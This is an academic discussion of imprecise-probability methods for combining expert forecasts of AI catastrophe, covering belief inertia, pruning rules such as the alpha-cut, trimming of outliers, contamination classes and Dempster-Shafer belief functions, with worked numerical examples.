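Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, examine two ways to avoid dilation: changing the rule for updating, or allowing only sets of probabilities that cannot dilate. In their paper on free evidence, they call changing the rule an unfruitful direction for the theory and deny that dilation is a good reason to stop updating each probability function in the set separately.

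The philosopher Henry Kyburg avoided dilation by always using the most precise estimate available, but Pedersen and Wheeler note that this puts his theory in conflict with Bayes' rule. Hibshman and Weninger (2021) take another approach in *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing*, adding further sets that represent confidence about the original probability functions. They conjecture that with enough layers this confidence spreads evenly over the original set, which would bring back the weights that credal sets were meant to avoid.

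Both strategies look worse for a panel of experts than for a single reasoner. Changing the update rule would assign M and N opinions that they do not hold after the test, even though each has followed Bayes' rule. Restricting the permitted sets would mean excluding one of them or requiring them to agree, before the test, about what it would show. Either restriction would remove the disagreement that the set was supposed to represent.

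## Removing experts whose predictions fail

When a panel updates each member's probability function separately, A and C remain in the set on equal terms after the warning event W, although C predicted it much better. As Cattaneo points out in *Unreliable Probabilities and Statistical Learning*, updating this way discards what the evidence reveals about who predicts better. As a result, no amount of evidence narrows the range for some sets.

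### Members who do not learn

Suppose you are about to toss a coin and know nothing about its bias. Some philosophers think your opinion should include every probability function that the evidence allows, so your credence in heads would cover everything between 0 and 1. If you then see 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, every function in the set moves towards one-half, but the range stays as wide as before, as Vallinder explains in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*. This is because, for any value in the range, some function started far enough from one-half and responds weakly enough to evidence to end up there. Philosophers call this failure of the range to narrow belief inertia.

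*How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley, 2022) gives a formula that shows how stubbornness works. A learner starts with credence γ in heads and gives it the weight of λ imaginary tosses. After h heads in n real tosses, the learner's credence is (λγ + h)/(λ + n). A learner who starts at 0.1 with a λ of one million, and then sees 900 heads in 1,000 tosses, moves to 0.1008.

Excluding extreme starting opinions does not solve the problem. Vallinder proves that if members may start anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, for example, the range still covers that whole interval after any record of tosses, because λ can be arbitrarily large. Capping λ does work. If no member's λ exceeds 10, then 500 heads in 1,000 tosses leave a range of about 0.495 to 0.505. But somebody has to choose the cap, and Vallinder objects that such choices go beyond the evidence, which the set was meant to avoid.

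Inertia is less of a problem for a panel of experts, because its set contains the opinions of actual people and need not include every possible opinion. A single member can still cause it. Peden explains in *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* that a probability function that gives a proposition 0 or 1 keeps that value whatever the evidence, short of proof or disproof. The AI researchers who answered the 2023 survey gave figures from 0% to 100%, so a set based on a literal reading of their answers would keep its full range until the question was settled.

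Less extreme experts can have the same effect. Suppose S joins the panel with A's credence in D, 0.001, but thinks W has a probability of 0.1 whether or not D is true. After five independent warnings, A's credence has risen to 0.886 and S's is still 0.001, so S alone keeps the lower bound that low. S gave that run of warnings a probability of 1 in 100,000, while C gave it about 1 in 50. It seems reasonable to ask why S should still set the bound.

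### Rules for pruning

Pruning means removing members who gave too low a probability to what happened. Three of the rules below follow the same steps:

1. Write down the probability that each member gave to the evidence.
2. Find the highest of these probabilities.
3. Decide who stays.
4. Update those members by Bayes' rule.

The rules differ in step 3. Full conditioning, the rule used so far, keeps every expert who gave the evidence a probability above zero. Maximum-likelihood updating, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1993, keeps only the experts who gave it the highest probability. The α-cut is between these extremes. Cattaneo's *A Continuous Updating Rule for Imprecise Probabilities* defines it as keeping every expert whose probability for the evidence is at least α times the highest, where α is a number between 0 and 1.

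*Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (Cheng 2021) proposes another intermediate rule, which moves every probability function in the set a fixed fraction of the way towards the best predictor before updating. The moved functions are compromises between members of the set, so the rule is meant for a convex set such as the hull.

| Rule | Who stays | D if W happens | D if W does not happen |
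|---|---|---|---|
| Full conditioning | Everyone above zero | 0.006, 0.24, 0.667 | 0.0004, 0.023, 0.129 |
| α-cut with α = 0.5 | Everyone with at least half the highest probability | 0.24, 0.667 | 0.0004, 0.023, 0.129 |
| Maximum likelihood | The best predictor | 0.667 | 0.0004 |
| Relative maximum likelihood, on the hull | Everyone, after moving halfway to the best predictor | 0.463 to 0.667 | 0.0004 to 0.060 |

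Experts A, B and C gave W probabilities of 0.1005, 0.125 and 0.225. If W happens and α = 0.5, the threshold is half of C's probability, or 0.1125, so A is removed and B narrowly stays. If W does not happen, C is the worst predictor, but the probability C gave to that outcome (0.775) is still 86% of A's (0.8995), so no one is removed.

Applying the same cut to the hull gives a different result. A compromise that gives D a probability of p gives W a probability of 0.1 + 0.5p, and every compromise with p of at least 0.025 passes. For the compromise at p = 0.025, the probability of W rises from 0.1125 to 0.133, which replaces 0.24 as the lower bound. That compromise can be made by mixing about 90% of A with 10% of C, so the panel has removed A but kept an opinion that is mostly A's. Under full conditioning, the hull and the unmixed set always had the same bounds, but with pruning their bounds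 can differ.

Cheng's rule has a different weakness when W does not happen. C predicted that outcome almost as well as A did, but moving everyone halfway towards A still cuts the upper bound from 0.129 to 0.060. Cheng allows the fraction to vary between events, which could prevent this drop, but somebody would then have to choose a fraction for every observation.

Cattaneo's example of unreliable reports is a good argument for the α-cut. An analyst starts in near-complete ignorance about how often some trial succeeds, then reads that seven of nine trials succeeded. If the reports are always right, full conditioning gives success on the tenth trial a lower probability of 0.7. If each report has even a tiny chance of being wrong, the lower probability falls to 0, because some members of the set give failure such a high probability that all seven reported successes are best explained as errors.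 With an α-cut at 0.01, the lower probability is 0.701 if the reports are always right and 0.727 if one in ten is wrong. A sceptic about AI risk who attributes every reported incident to hype or faulty testing is like those members of the set. The α-cut would remove the sceptic if other people had given the reports a much higher probability.

### What pruning costs

Gong and Meng warn in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) that different rules for updating a set of probabilities often lead to incompatible conclusions, so choosing a rule takes judgement. Even a single rule can give conflicting results if the same evidence arrives in a different order.

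Suppose the panel observes two periods, one with a warning and one without. Under maximum likelihood, if the warning comes first, only C remains, and C ends up giving D a probability of 0.471. If the quiet period comes first, only A remains, and A ends up giving D a probability of 0.003. The α-cut at 0.5 is less erratic, but it still removes A in the first case and nobody in the second. The result also depends on how the evidence is grouped. If the panel learns of two warnings together, the cut removes both A and B. If it learns of them one at a time, B remains, because after the first warning B gives the second a probability of 0.22, just over half of C's 0.433.

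Grove and Halpern (1998), in *Updating Sets of Probabilities*, treat this as violating the formal condition that updating on two pieces of evidence in turn should give the same result as updating on both at once. Maximum likelihood also violates their condition that updating a set should give the same result as updating each of its members separately. They prove that full conditioning is the only rule that meets these two conditions and five others. But they don't find all seven compelling, and they expect maximum likelihood to be appropriate in some circumstances.

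A panel can avoid the dependence on order by scoring each expert's whole record and applying the cut to all the original members every time. Cattaneo similarly suggests keeping the members' scores as part of the model. Removed experts can then return, so a single quiet period after W would readmit A. The panel still has to decide when the records begin, much as someone who reweights a linear pool has to decide when the weights were equal.

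Pruning also makes the order of pooling and updating matter again, so sets lose external Bayesianity, which was part of their appeal. If A, B and C update on W privately and the panel then collects their opinions, it gets 0.006, 0.24 and 0.667, and it can't tell from those numbers who had expected W. If it forms the set first and prunes after W, it gets only 0.24 and 0.667.

Removing experts can also lead you to make bets that together are certain to lose money. In *Coherence, Learning and Invariance*, Bradley gives an example that he credits to Cattaneo. A fair coin decides which of two lotteries the organisers will draw, each with, say, 100 tickets. On heads they draw one that you know is fair, and on tails one that you know nothing about. You would pay up to 50 cents for a contract that pays $1 on heads. The organisers then announce that ticket 37 has won, but not in which lottery. The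 members of your set who thought the unknown lottery was rigged in favour of 37 predicted this far better than the others. With α = 0.5, the members who survive all give tails a probability of at least 98%, so you would now pay up to 98 cents for a contract that pays $1 on tails. You would then have spent up to $1.48 on two contracts that together pay $1. The same loss would follow whichever ticket won.

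Under full conditioning, the range for heads would only dilate, and you would pay nothing for the second contract. An α below about 0.02 would also prevent the loss here, but Bradley leaves open whether a small enough α always would. The loss can occur only if, whatever the result, some member of the set predicted it, which is more likely in a survey of thousands than in a panel of three.

### A simulation with biased coins

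In *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) tested an α-cut in a betting game. In each of 1,000 rounds, a player saw four more tosses of a coin with a fixed, unknown bias, then bet on heads, bet on tails or abstained. The price of a bet varied at random. They ran the game with coins whose chance of heads was 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.

One player, called Stan, is an ordinary Bayesian who starts with credence spread evenly over the possible biases. A second player starts with a set of credence functions whose initial credences in heads range from 0.01 to 0.99, and conditions every function. A third starts with the same set but uses an α-cut with α = 0.75. Both players with sets judge a bet by weighting its best expected payoff by three-quarters and its worst by one-quarter.

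The α-cut made no significant difference to profits. Both players who used sets of probabilities matched Stan on the more balanced coins and did worse on the heavily biased ones. Peden and colleagues also tested a method they call Calibration, which derives its ranges from confidence intervals. It matched Stan despite starting from complete ignorance. They conclude that anyone willing to accept the α-cut's problems would do better with Calibration.

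However, the simulated player does not follow Cattaneo's rule. In one of the paper's examples, the player has seen eight heads in nine tosses. Its lowest credence in each outcome is 0.75 times its highest, so it treats heads as at least 0.736 probable and tails as at least 0.688 probable. No probability function can satisfy both minimums. In a variant of the game, such a player pays 0.6 each for a bet on heads and a bet on tails, although only one of them can pay out 1. Peden and colleagues count this against the α-cut.

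Cattaneo's rule instead compares the probabilities that members gave to the tosses already seen. It leaves a single set of functions, so it can't produce this contradiction. After eight heads in nine tosses, the remaining credences in heads would range from roughly 0.8 to 0.95. At the example's price of 0.7, a player using this rule would bet on heads, as Stan does, whereas the simulated player bets on tails. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about pruning by track record.

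A problem that Peden and colleagues call local inertia also depends on how one applies the cut. Their player starts from complete ignorance, sees 200 heads in a row, and still has a range of 0.75 to 1 for the probability of heads. The range does get stuck like this if one judges members on each toss separately, because a member who always gives heads a probability of 0.75 always passes. A cut based on the whole record of 200 tosses would raise the lower bound above 0.998.

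### How strict the cut should be

Another of Peden and colleagues' objections does apply to Cattaneo's rule. With α = 0.75, a single toss that lands heads removes the hypothesis that the coin is fair. With α = 0.5, a single roll of a die removes the hypothesis that the die is fair. They suggest rejecting a probability function only if it made the total evidence less likely than not. That would protect the fair-coin hypothesis but not A, since all three experts thought W improbable. Any detailed record is improbable on every view, which is why the α-cut compares members with one another.

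A lower α better protects an expert whose probabilities are correct. A gave W a probability of about 10%, so a cut at 0.5 has about a 10% chance of removing A at the first opportunity, even if all of A's probabilities are correct. For a panel that scores whole records, Ville's inequality limits the long-run risk. If A's probabilities are correct, the chance that a given rival's record ever becomes more than 1/α times as good as A's is at most α, which is 50% for α = 0.5 and 1% for α = 0.01.

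If experts agree about what warnings mean, their records can also diverge only so far. However many warnings arrive, A's probability for the whole record never falls below 0.4% of C's, because that is the ratio of their starting credences in D. With a cut at 0.003, warnings would therefore never remove A, but five would remove S. This seems the right distinction. A started low but learns from the evidence, so conditioning already raises A's estimate, while S would ignore any number of warnings. A stricter cut removes A for a wrong starting estimate. It is also lopsided, because at α = 0.5 a single warning removes A, but no number of quiet periods would remove C, who thought a catastrophe unlikely anyway.

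### Discrediting a forecaster before a catastrophe

Real questions that resolve soon are rarely as informative about D as W is. If experts agree that an event has probability a if D is true and b if it is false, an expert with credence p in D gives the event a probability of b + (a − b)p. Credences of 0.12% and 20%, the final medians from the 2023 adversarial collaboration, would lead to predictions of about 10% and 20% for an event like W, which is six times as probable if D is true as if it is false. For an event with a probability of 15% if D is true and 10% if it is false, the predictions would be 10% and 11%, and it would take many such events to tell the two track records apart.

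According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the collaboration's participants looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their own beliefs about AI risk. Such questions help participants update their beliefs, but the answers will discredit someone only if the two sides also predict different ones. When forecasters make very different near-term predictions, it is usually because they disagree about something other than D, such as how fast AI will improve.

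By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had resolved, so some of its forecasts could be scored. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that AI progress surprised nearly all participants, and that it surprised the superforecasters most.

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
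|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If each group were a single forecaster, an α-cut at 0.5 would remove the superforecasters on any one of these rows. Since they also gave much lower probabilities of extinction from AI, the lower bound for that risk would rise. However, the superforecasters did better than the experts on climate technology. For example, their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, while the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

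Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risks, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. Removing the least accurate participants would therefore not have favoured either the worried or the unworried. A good score also doesn't necessarily show much insight. A simple algorithm that predicted no change did at least as well as individual forecasters, partly because many questions were about improbable events that didn't happen. A forecaster could do well on such questions by always expecting little change, but that habit would prepare them poorly for judging the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe.

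The more worried group did better on the AI questions, which are arguably the only ones that should count for AI risk. But the four outcomes in the table all depended heavily on how quickly AI models improved, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Somebody who underestimated that speed could still be right that capable AI systems will be safe. If a superforecaster thinks faster progress makes catastrophe more likely, conditioning on the benchmark results has already raised their estimate. Removing them as well is justified only if people who forecast AI progress badly also tend to judge its dangers badly, and the tournament has not shown that they do.

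More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%. If he has, any α above about 0.11 would remove someone with the superforecasters' view. If he hasn't, the two groups will have given the actual outcome 99% and 91%, and only an α above 0.92 would remove anyone. The institute also plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on existential risk. Accuracy over that period would be more relevant to D than accuracy over three years.

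## When one extreme opinion sets the bounds

Suppose a fourth expert, Z, joins A, B and C and gives D a credence of 0.99. The panel's range grows from [0.001, 0.25] to [0.001, 0.99]. The upper bound would be 0.99 no matter how many other experts there were or how closely they agreed with each other.

Z also moves the averages. The linear pool rises from 0.100 to 0.323, the geometric pool from 0.025 to 0.170, and the median from 0.05 to 0.15. But a single expert has less effect on an average as the panel grows. If Z joins 99 experts who all say 0.05, the linear pool is 0.059 and the median is still 0.05, while the set's range is [0.05, 0.99].

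### Why the range only grows

Because a new member can never narrow the range, its width depends partly on how many people the organisers asked. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, about one respondent in twenty gave a figure of 70% or more. A panel of three drawn at random from all the respondents would have about a 14% chance of including at least one such person. The chance rises to 64% for a panel of 20 and 99% for a panel of 100. Two panels drawn from the same profession could therefore publish very different upper bounds only because one was larger.

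Nau (1999), in *The Aggregation of Imprecise Probabilities*, objects to combining everyone's sets because consulting more people should at least sometimes make a group's opinion more precise. He adds that this method leaves no room to give better-informed people more weight. Keeping only the probability functions that all the experts accept is no better. When each expert has a single function, none remain if any two experts differ.

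Stewart and Ojea Quintana reply that it depends on what the pooling is for. If the aim is to find what a group's members already agree on, the area of agreement should shrink as more views are added. On their account, a group reduces its uncertainty by investigating, and counting opinions is no substitute. An outsider who thinks some experts are badly informed is instead treating the experts' opinions as evidence, and should say how probable each expert's answer would be if D were true and if it were false.

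This answers Nau on the question of shared ground. It helps a minister less, because a minister usually wants to treat the opinions as evidence and does not know those probabilities. Investigation can also be slow. If Z agrees with the others about what the warning event W means, it would take seven periods without a warning to lower Z's probability to about 0.25, where C began.

The extreme opinion may be insincere. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine an expert who knows that the group will keep everyone's opinion and reports a credence near 0 or 1 to sway the group. The group could end up with a range like [0.01, 0.99], which rules out almost nothing. If C privately believed 0.25 but reported 0.99, the panel's upper bound would rise by 0.74, and no report from A or B could lower it. A regulator who judges every option by its worst case would then be following C alone. Elkin and Pettigrew also describe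 a sincere case, in which a colleague denies that 2 + 2 = 4 and the set gives his opinion the same standing as everyone else's.

### Cutting off the ends

The simplest remedy is trimming. Put the n credences in order, p₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ p₍ₙ₎, drop the k lowest and the k highest, and report

[p₍ₖ₊₁₎, p₍ₙ₋ₖ₎].

Dropping the highest and lowest answers (k = 1) gives the panel of A, B, C and Z a range of [0.05, 0.25]. If at most k people exaggerate, the upper bound can't exceed the highest sincere credence, because at least one of the top k + 1 answers is sincere. Dropping a fixed share of the answers at each end instead gives a quantile range, which doesn't tend to widen as the panel grows. That range may still be wide. For example, dropping 5% of the researchers' 2023 answers at each end leaves a range of 0% to 70%.

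Trimming the experts' credences separately for each proposition can leave numbers that fit no probability function. With three experts and k = 1, only the median remains, and the medians for three outcomes need not add up to 1. The panel can avoid this by dropping whole experts instead of individual credences, but then it has to decide which question to use to identify outliers, since an expert with an unremarkable credence in D may have very unusual views about misuse.

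### Limiting the weights

A gentler approach keeps everyone and limits how much any one opinion can count. Because the full hull ignores how many experts hold each opinion, Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2010), in *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions*, would let the decision maker choose a set Λ of acceptable weightings and keep only the averages that use them:

{λ₁P₁ + … + λₙPₙ : (λ₁, …, λₙ) is in Λ}.

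The result is a linear pool if Λ contains one weighting and the full hull if it contains every weighting. Suppose Λ contains every weighting that gives no expert more than twice an equal share, which is 0.2 on a panel of ten. Nine experts at 0.4 and one at 0.1 then give a range of [0.34, 0.4], while nine at 0.1 and one at 0.4 give [0.1, 0.16], so the range again depends on how many experts hold each view.

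Crès and his co-authors derive this form from a unanimity condition on decision makers who judge options by their worst case. Hill (2012), in *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions*, shows that no other kind of rule respects the experts' unanimous preferences if the decision maker's valuation of an option may depend only on the experts' valuations of that option. Neither result helps with choosing Λ.

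Athanassoglou and Bosetti (2015), in *Setting Environmental Policy When Experts Disagree*, propose a choice with a single parameter, partly to guard against outliers. They admit every weighting whose distance from equal weights is at most b:

√((λ₁ − 1/n)² + … + (λₙ − 1/n)²) ≤ b.

As long as no weight reaches zero, the range is the linear pool plus or minus b√n times the standard deviation of the experts' credences. With b = 0.2, the range for A, B and C is [0.063, 0.138]. Athanassoglou and Bosetti applied the method to experts' forecasts of the cost of solar power. They found that doubling the European Union's research spending would probably pay off even after allowing for the disagreement, while a 50% increase would probably always be worse than either doubling it or leaving it alone.

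Nau's own remedy lets the experts set the weights by how much they would bet. Each expert has a limited stake and states how much of it they would risk at each bound, so one who isn't serious about 0.99 would risk little there. This only weakly discourages insincere bounds on D, since nobody could collect on a bet that D is true.

### Contamination around a single estimate

Robust statistics, the study of methods that tolerate some error in their data or assumptions, starts from the other end. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, take one central probability function P₀ and ask what follows if it is partly wrong. The contamination class contains every function of the form

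(1 − ε)P₀ + εQ,

where ε is the amount of error thought possible. If nothing restricts Q, it can give D any probability from 0 to 1. Let p₀ be the central probability of D. Setting Q's probability to 0 gives the lower bound, (1 − ε)p₀, and setting it to 1 gives the upper bound, (1 − ε)p₀ + ε. The range for D is therefore

[(1 − ε)p₀, (1 − ε)p₀ + ε],

and its width is always ε.

When p₀ is small, nearly all of the upper bound comes from ε. With p₀ = 0.001 and ε = 0.05, the range is [0.00095, 0.051]. If p₀ were a hundred times smaller, the upper bound would still be 0.050. A reader who saw "up to 5%" would therefore learn the assumption about error but almost nothing about what the experts think of AI. The upper bound stays within twice p₀ only if ε is at most p₀/(1 − p₀), which is about 0.001 here.

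*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) shows that the class consists of exactly those functions that give every event at least 1 − ε times its central probability. This is why the probability of D can fall by at most 5% of its value but can rise fiftyfold.

Other neighbourhoods of P₀ are lopsided in the opposite direction. In the pari-mutuel model, which *Nearly-Linear uncertainty measures* (2019) compares with contamination, the upper bound is (1 + δ)p₀, capped at 1. With δ = 1 and p₀ = 0.001, the upper bound is 0.002 and the lower bound is 0. In these examples, the choice between the two models changes the upper bound by a factor of about 25, even though the experts' opinions are the same.

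Unrestricted contamination also creates uncertainty that nobody on the panel has expressed. If three experts all say 0.001, the group's set still includes probabilities as high as 0.051. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) shows that, for a group that judges by the worst case, two unanimity conditions together rule this out. They require the group's set to contain only weighted averages of its members' probability functions.

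### Contamination within the hull

The panel can meet that requirement by letting Q range only over the experts' hull. Let P₀ be the equal-weight linear pool, and let Q be any compromise with weights α₁, …, αₙ. Then

(1 − ε)P₀ + εQ = Σ [(1 − ε)/n + εαᵢ] Pᵢ.

Each expert gets a weight of at least (1 − ε)/n, and the remaining ε can be divided among them in any way. The set is just the linear pool at ε = 0 and the full hull at ε = 1. In between, the lower bound for D is (1 − ε) times the linear pool plus ε times the lowest credence, and the upper bound uses the highest credence instead. For A, B and C, the linear pool is 0.100 and the credences run from 0.001 to 0.25, so ε = 0.3 gives a range of 0.071 to 0.145.

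Adding Z changes this to [0.226, 0.523], which does not overlap the old range. Every opinion in the old range is now excluded, whereas under the full hull Z could only add opinions. This happens because Z raises the linear pool at the centre. The higher centre accounts for all of the rise in the lower bound and about two-fifths of the rise in the upper bound.

A more robust centre, such as the median instead of the linear pool, therefore helps. With the median, adding Z moves the range from [0.035, 0.110] to [0.105, 0.402]. The upper bound still rises sharply because Z can receive up to 0.3 of the weight. If the panel also trims the hull to [0.05, 0.25] after Z joins, the range is [0.120, 0.180].

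A midpoint would be a bad choice of centre, because only the two most extreme experts affect it. *Attitude toward imprecise information* (Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues, 2008) shrinks a set towards its Steiner point, a kind of geometric centre, which for a yes-or-no question is halfway between the bounds. With ε = 0.3, A, B and C have a range of [0.088, 0.163], and adding Z changes it to [0.347, 0.644]. The midpoint therefore suits imprecise information about a single quantity better than a panel with an outlier.

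The table compares the remedies. Its last row uses the linear pool as the centre. The third panel consists of Z and 99 experts who each give a probability of 0.05.

| Rule | A, B and C | A, B, C and Z | 99 experts and Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hull | 0.001 to 0.25 | 0.001 to 0.99 | 0.05 to 0.99 |
| Drop the highest and lowest credence | 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.05 |
| At most twice an equal share each | 0.017 to 0.183 | 0.026 to 0.620 | 0.05 to 0.069 |
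| Within b = 0.2 of equal weights | 0.063 to 0.138 | 0.164 to 0.481 | 0.05 to 0.246 |
| Contamination within the hull, ε = 0.3 | 0.071 to 0.145 | 0.226 to 0.523 | 0.057 to 0.339 |

On a small panel, only trimming substantially limits Z's effect. On the large panel, a fixed b or ε still lets one person raise the upper bound to several times what everyone else believes. A cap that shrinks as the panel grows prevents this, which seems a good reason to prefer it for surveys.

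### What the remedies cost

A pool with fixed limits on its weights still meets most of the pooling conditions. The range for D still depends only on the experts' credences in D and stays between the highest and lowest of them. But external Bayesianity fails, as it does for a linear pool, because learning changes the weights and the new weights may fall outside the limits. Suppose A, B and C use contamination within the hull at ε = 0.3, and the warning event W happens. Their range becomes [0.313, 0.505] if they pool before updating and [0.215, 0.413] if they update before pooling.

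Trimming does better on this point. If the experts all interpret new evidence the same way, it doesn't change the order of their estimates on a yes-or-no question, so the trimmed range is the same whether the panel trims before or after updating. With several outcomes, the order can change. Evidence of loss of control could raise the estimate of an expert who fears loss of control above that of an expert who fears misuse, and the panel would then drop a different person.

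Someone also has to justify ε, and researchers interpret it in incompatible ways. Berger and Berliner treat it as how wrong the central estimate might be. Gajdos and his co-authors treat it as how much the decision maker dislikes imprecise information, so two ministers with the same advice could properly choose different values. Data can settle the value of ε when there are repeated trials. *An Imprecise SHAP as a Tool for Explaining the Class Probability Distributions* (2021) relates ε to a standard model for counts, in which ε = s/(m + s) after m observations and the constant s sets how fast the range narrows. There have been no trials for D, so m = 0 and the formula gives ε = 1, which represents complete ignorance.

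The most defensible approach is probably to vary ε and see when the recommendation changes, as Athanassoglou and Bosetti suggest for people who distrust their decision rule. Suppose a regulator acts on any risk above 8%. For A, B and C, every function in the restricted hull exceeds 8% as long as ε is below about 0.20. The regulator then only has to decide whether 0.20 is a generous allowance for doubt about equal weights, which is easier than defending one exact value of ε.

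The worst problem with trimming is that the outlier may be right. Unlike pruning, which drops people whose predictions failed, trimming drops people for disagreeing with their colleagues. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a participant who had given AI a 60% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 would have been right, but would also have been an obvious candidate for trimming.

For a rare catastrophe, wrongly dropping an outlier also changes the estimate much more at the top of the range than at the bottom. Suppose a minister thinks B is right with probability 95% and that an outlier is right otherwise. If the outlier is Z, the minister's credence in D should be 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.99, or 0.097, nearly twice B's figure. If the outlier is A, it should be 0.048. Dropping A barely changes the estimated risk, while dropping Z nearly halves it, so a rule that treats both ends alike isn't neutral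 in its effects.

Elkin and Pettigrew see no settled way to give some experts less weight within a set, and warn that excluding them altogether could leave one expert dictating the result. A panel that wants to discount Z has to ask for Z's reasons, because it can't tell from the credences alone whether Z is bluffing, confused or better informed than the rest. If it then discounts Z, it can still publish the untrimmed range beside the trimmed one, with the number of experts near each end.

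## Combining experts who report ranges or strength of evidence

Experts' opinions may be less exact than the answers a survey requires. Suppose A, B and C had each given a range for D instead of a single figure: 0.001 to 0.01 for A, 0.02 to 0.10 for B and 0.10 to 0.40 for C. There are three simple ways to combine these ranges.

| Operation | What it keeps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hull of the union | Everything from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound | 0.001 to 0.40 |
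| Intersection | Values inside every expert's range | Nothing |
| Averaged endpoints | The mean lower bound to the mean upper bound | 0.040 to 0.170 |

*On the closure of aggregation rules for imprecise probabilities* (Miranda and Montes, 2025) calls these operations disjunction, conjunction and mixture. Which one is suitable depends on what one believes about the experts.

### What each operation assumes

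In *Generalising the conjunction rule for aggregating conflicting expert opinions*, Troffaes (2006) explains the first two in terms of trust. Here, one person trusts another if they would pay any price for a bet that the other would. The intersection is the most cautious opinion for somebody who trusts every expert. With the hull, every expert can instead trust the group. The hull therefore suits a search for common ground, and Stewart and Ojea Quintana propose it for experts who hold sets of probabilities.

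The intersection makes sense when the experts have partial but correct information about one unknown quantity. *Combination of Upper and Lower Probabilities* (Cano, Moral and Verdegay-López, 2013) gives an example in which one source puts the chance of drawing a red ball from an urn between 0.75 and 0.85, and another puts it between 0.8 and 0.9. If both are right, the chance is between 0.8 and 0.85. But the sources must be describing the same conditions. Even if most computer science students are single and most young people are single, most young computer science students could be married. Similarly, it would be a mistake to intersect one expert's range for D given slow AI progress with another's range given strict regulation.

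When the experts contradict each other, as A and B do, the intersection is empty. The panel could then report the hull instead, but Troffaes points out that this policy is unstable. B's and C's ranges share only the value 0.10, so a panel of these two would report 0.10. If B lowered the upper bound from 0.10 to 0.099, the panel would report 0.02 to 0.40.

Averaging the endpoints avoids both the empty set and the very wide range, but Nau finds the theoretical reason for it unclear. Crès and colleagues give a partial reason. Their unanimity condition also applies to experts who hold sets of probability functions, where it leads to weighted averages of any one function from each expert's set. With equal weights, the endpoints of the resulting range are the averages of the experts' endpoints. Troffaes thinks it a bit ridiculous to insist on exact weights when the experts' own probabilities are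 inexact.

Averaging also brings back the problem that the result depends on whether the panel combines its views before or after updating on evidence. If the warning event W occurs and multiplies everyone's odds by 6, the panel's range is 0.201 to 0.551 when it averages first and 0.172 to 0.419 when the experts update first. The hull is 0.006 to 0.80 in either order.

Suppose A, B and C instead use Nau's betting method, with equal stakes, and would risk all of them at the bounds above. An opponent could buy bets on D from A at A's price of 0.01 and sell bets on D to C at 0.10. By balancing the two, the opponent would win about 3% of the panel's combined stake whatever happened. Nau uses the size of this sure profit to measure how badly the experts contradict each other. The probability that fits the panel's bets best is 0.10, where B and C's ranges meet. (Whether anyone can reward experts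 for reporting honest ranges is a separate problem.)

Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, asked 43 climate scientists for probability intervals for five major changes under global warming, involving the Atlantic overturning circulation, the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Amazon rainforest and El Niño. The answers showed great uncertainty, but they still supported cautious lower bounds on the probability of triggering at least one of the changes. These were 0.16 for warming of 2 to 4°C above the level in 2000, and 0.56 for warming above 4°C. A government can act on a lower bound of 0.56 without choosing a number inside anyone's interval. The lower bound for D in the invented panel, 0.001, is a much weaker basis for action.

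### Belief and Plausibility

An expert can report how strong the evidence is on each side instead of giving a range for a probability. Dempster-Shafer theory, which grew out of the statistician Arthur Dempster's work in the 1960s and a 1976 book by Glenn Shafer, provides a way to do this. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends the theory for AI.

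The expert divides one unit of "mass" among the possible answers, and may also give mass to a combination of answers. For D, the expert can put mass on "catastrophe", "no catastrophe" or "either". Mass on "either" represents ignorance. Lohn writes the result as a triplet, here [c, n, i], whose entries sum to 1.

Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. The triplet for rolling a star is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], because one side has a star, two don't and three are unknown.

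Belief in a proposition is the total mass on answers that guarantee it, and Plausibility is one minus the Belief in its negation. For D:

Belief = c

Plausibility = 1 − n = c + i

The die has a Belief of 1/6 for a star and a Plausibility of 4/6. Someone who considered only the sides they had seen would estimate the probability of a star at 1/3.

For one expert, these numbers behave like lower and upper probabilities. B's range of 0.02 to 0.10 becomes the triplet [0.02, 0.90, 0.08]. *A New Approach to Updating Beliefs* (2013) states that Belief is always the lower bound of the set of probability functions consistent with it. But the paper distinguishes two readings of Belief, as a generalised probability and as a representation of evidence. According to *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty*, Shafer takes the second reading. On that reading, a Belief of 0.02 means there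 is little evidence for a catastrophe, which is different from being willing to pay 2 cents for a contract worth $1 if one occurs.

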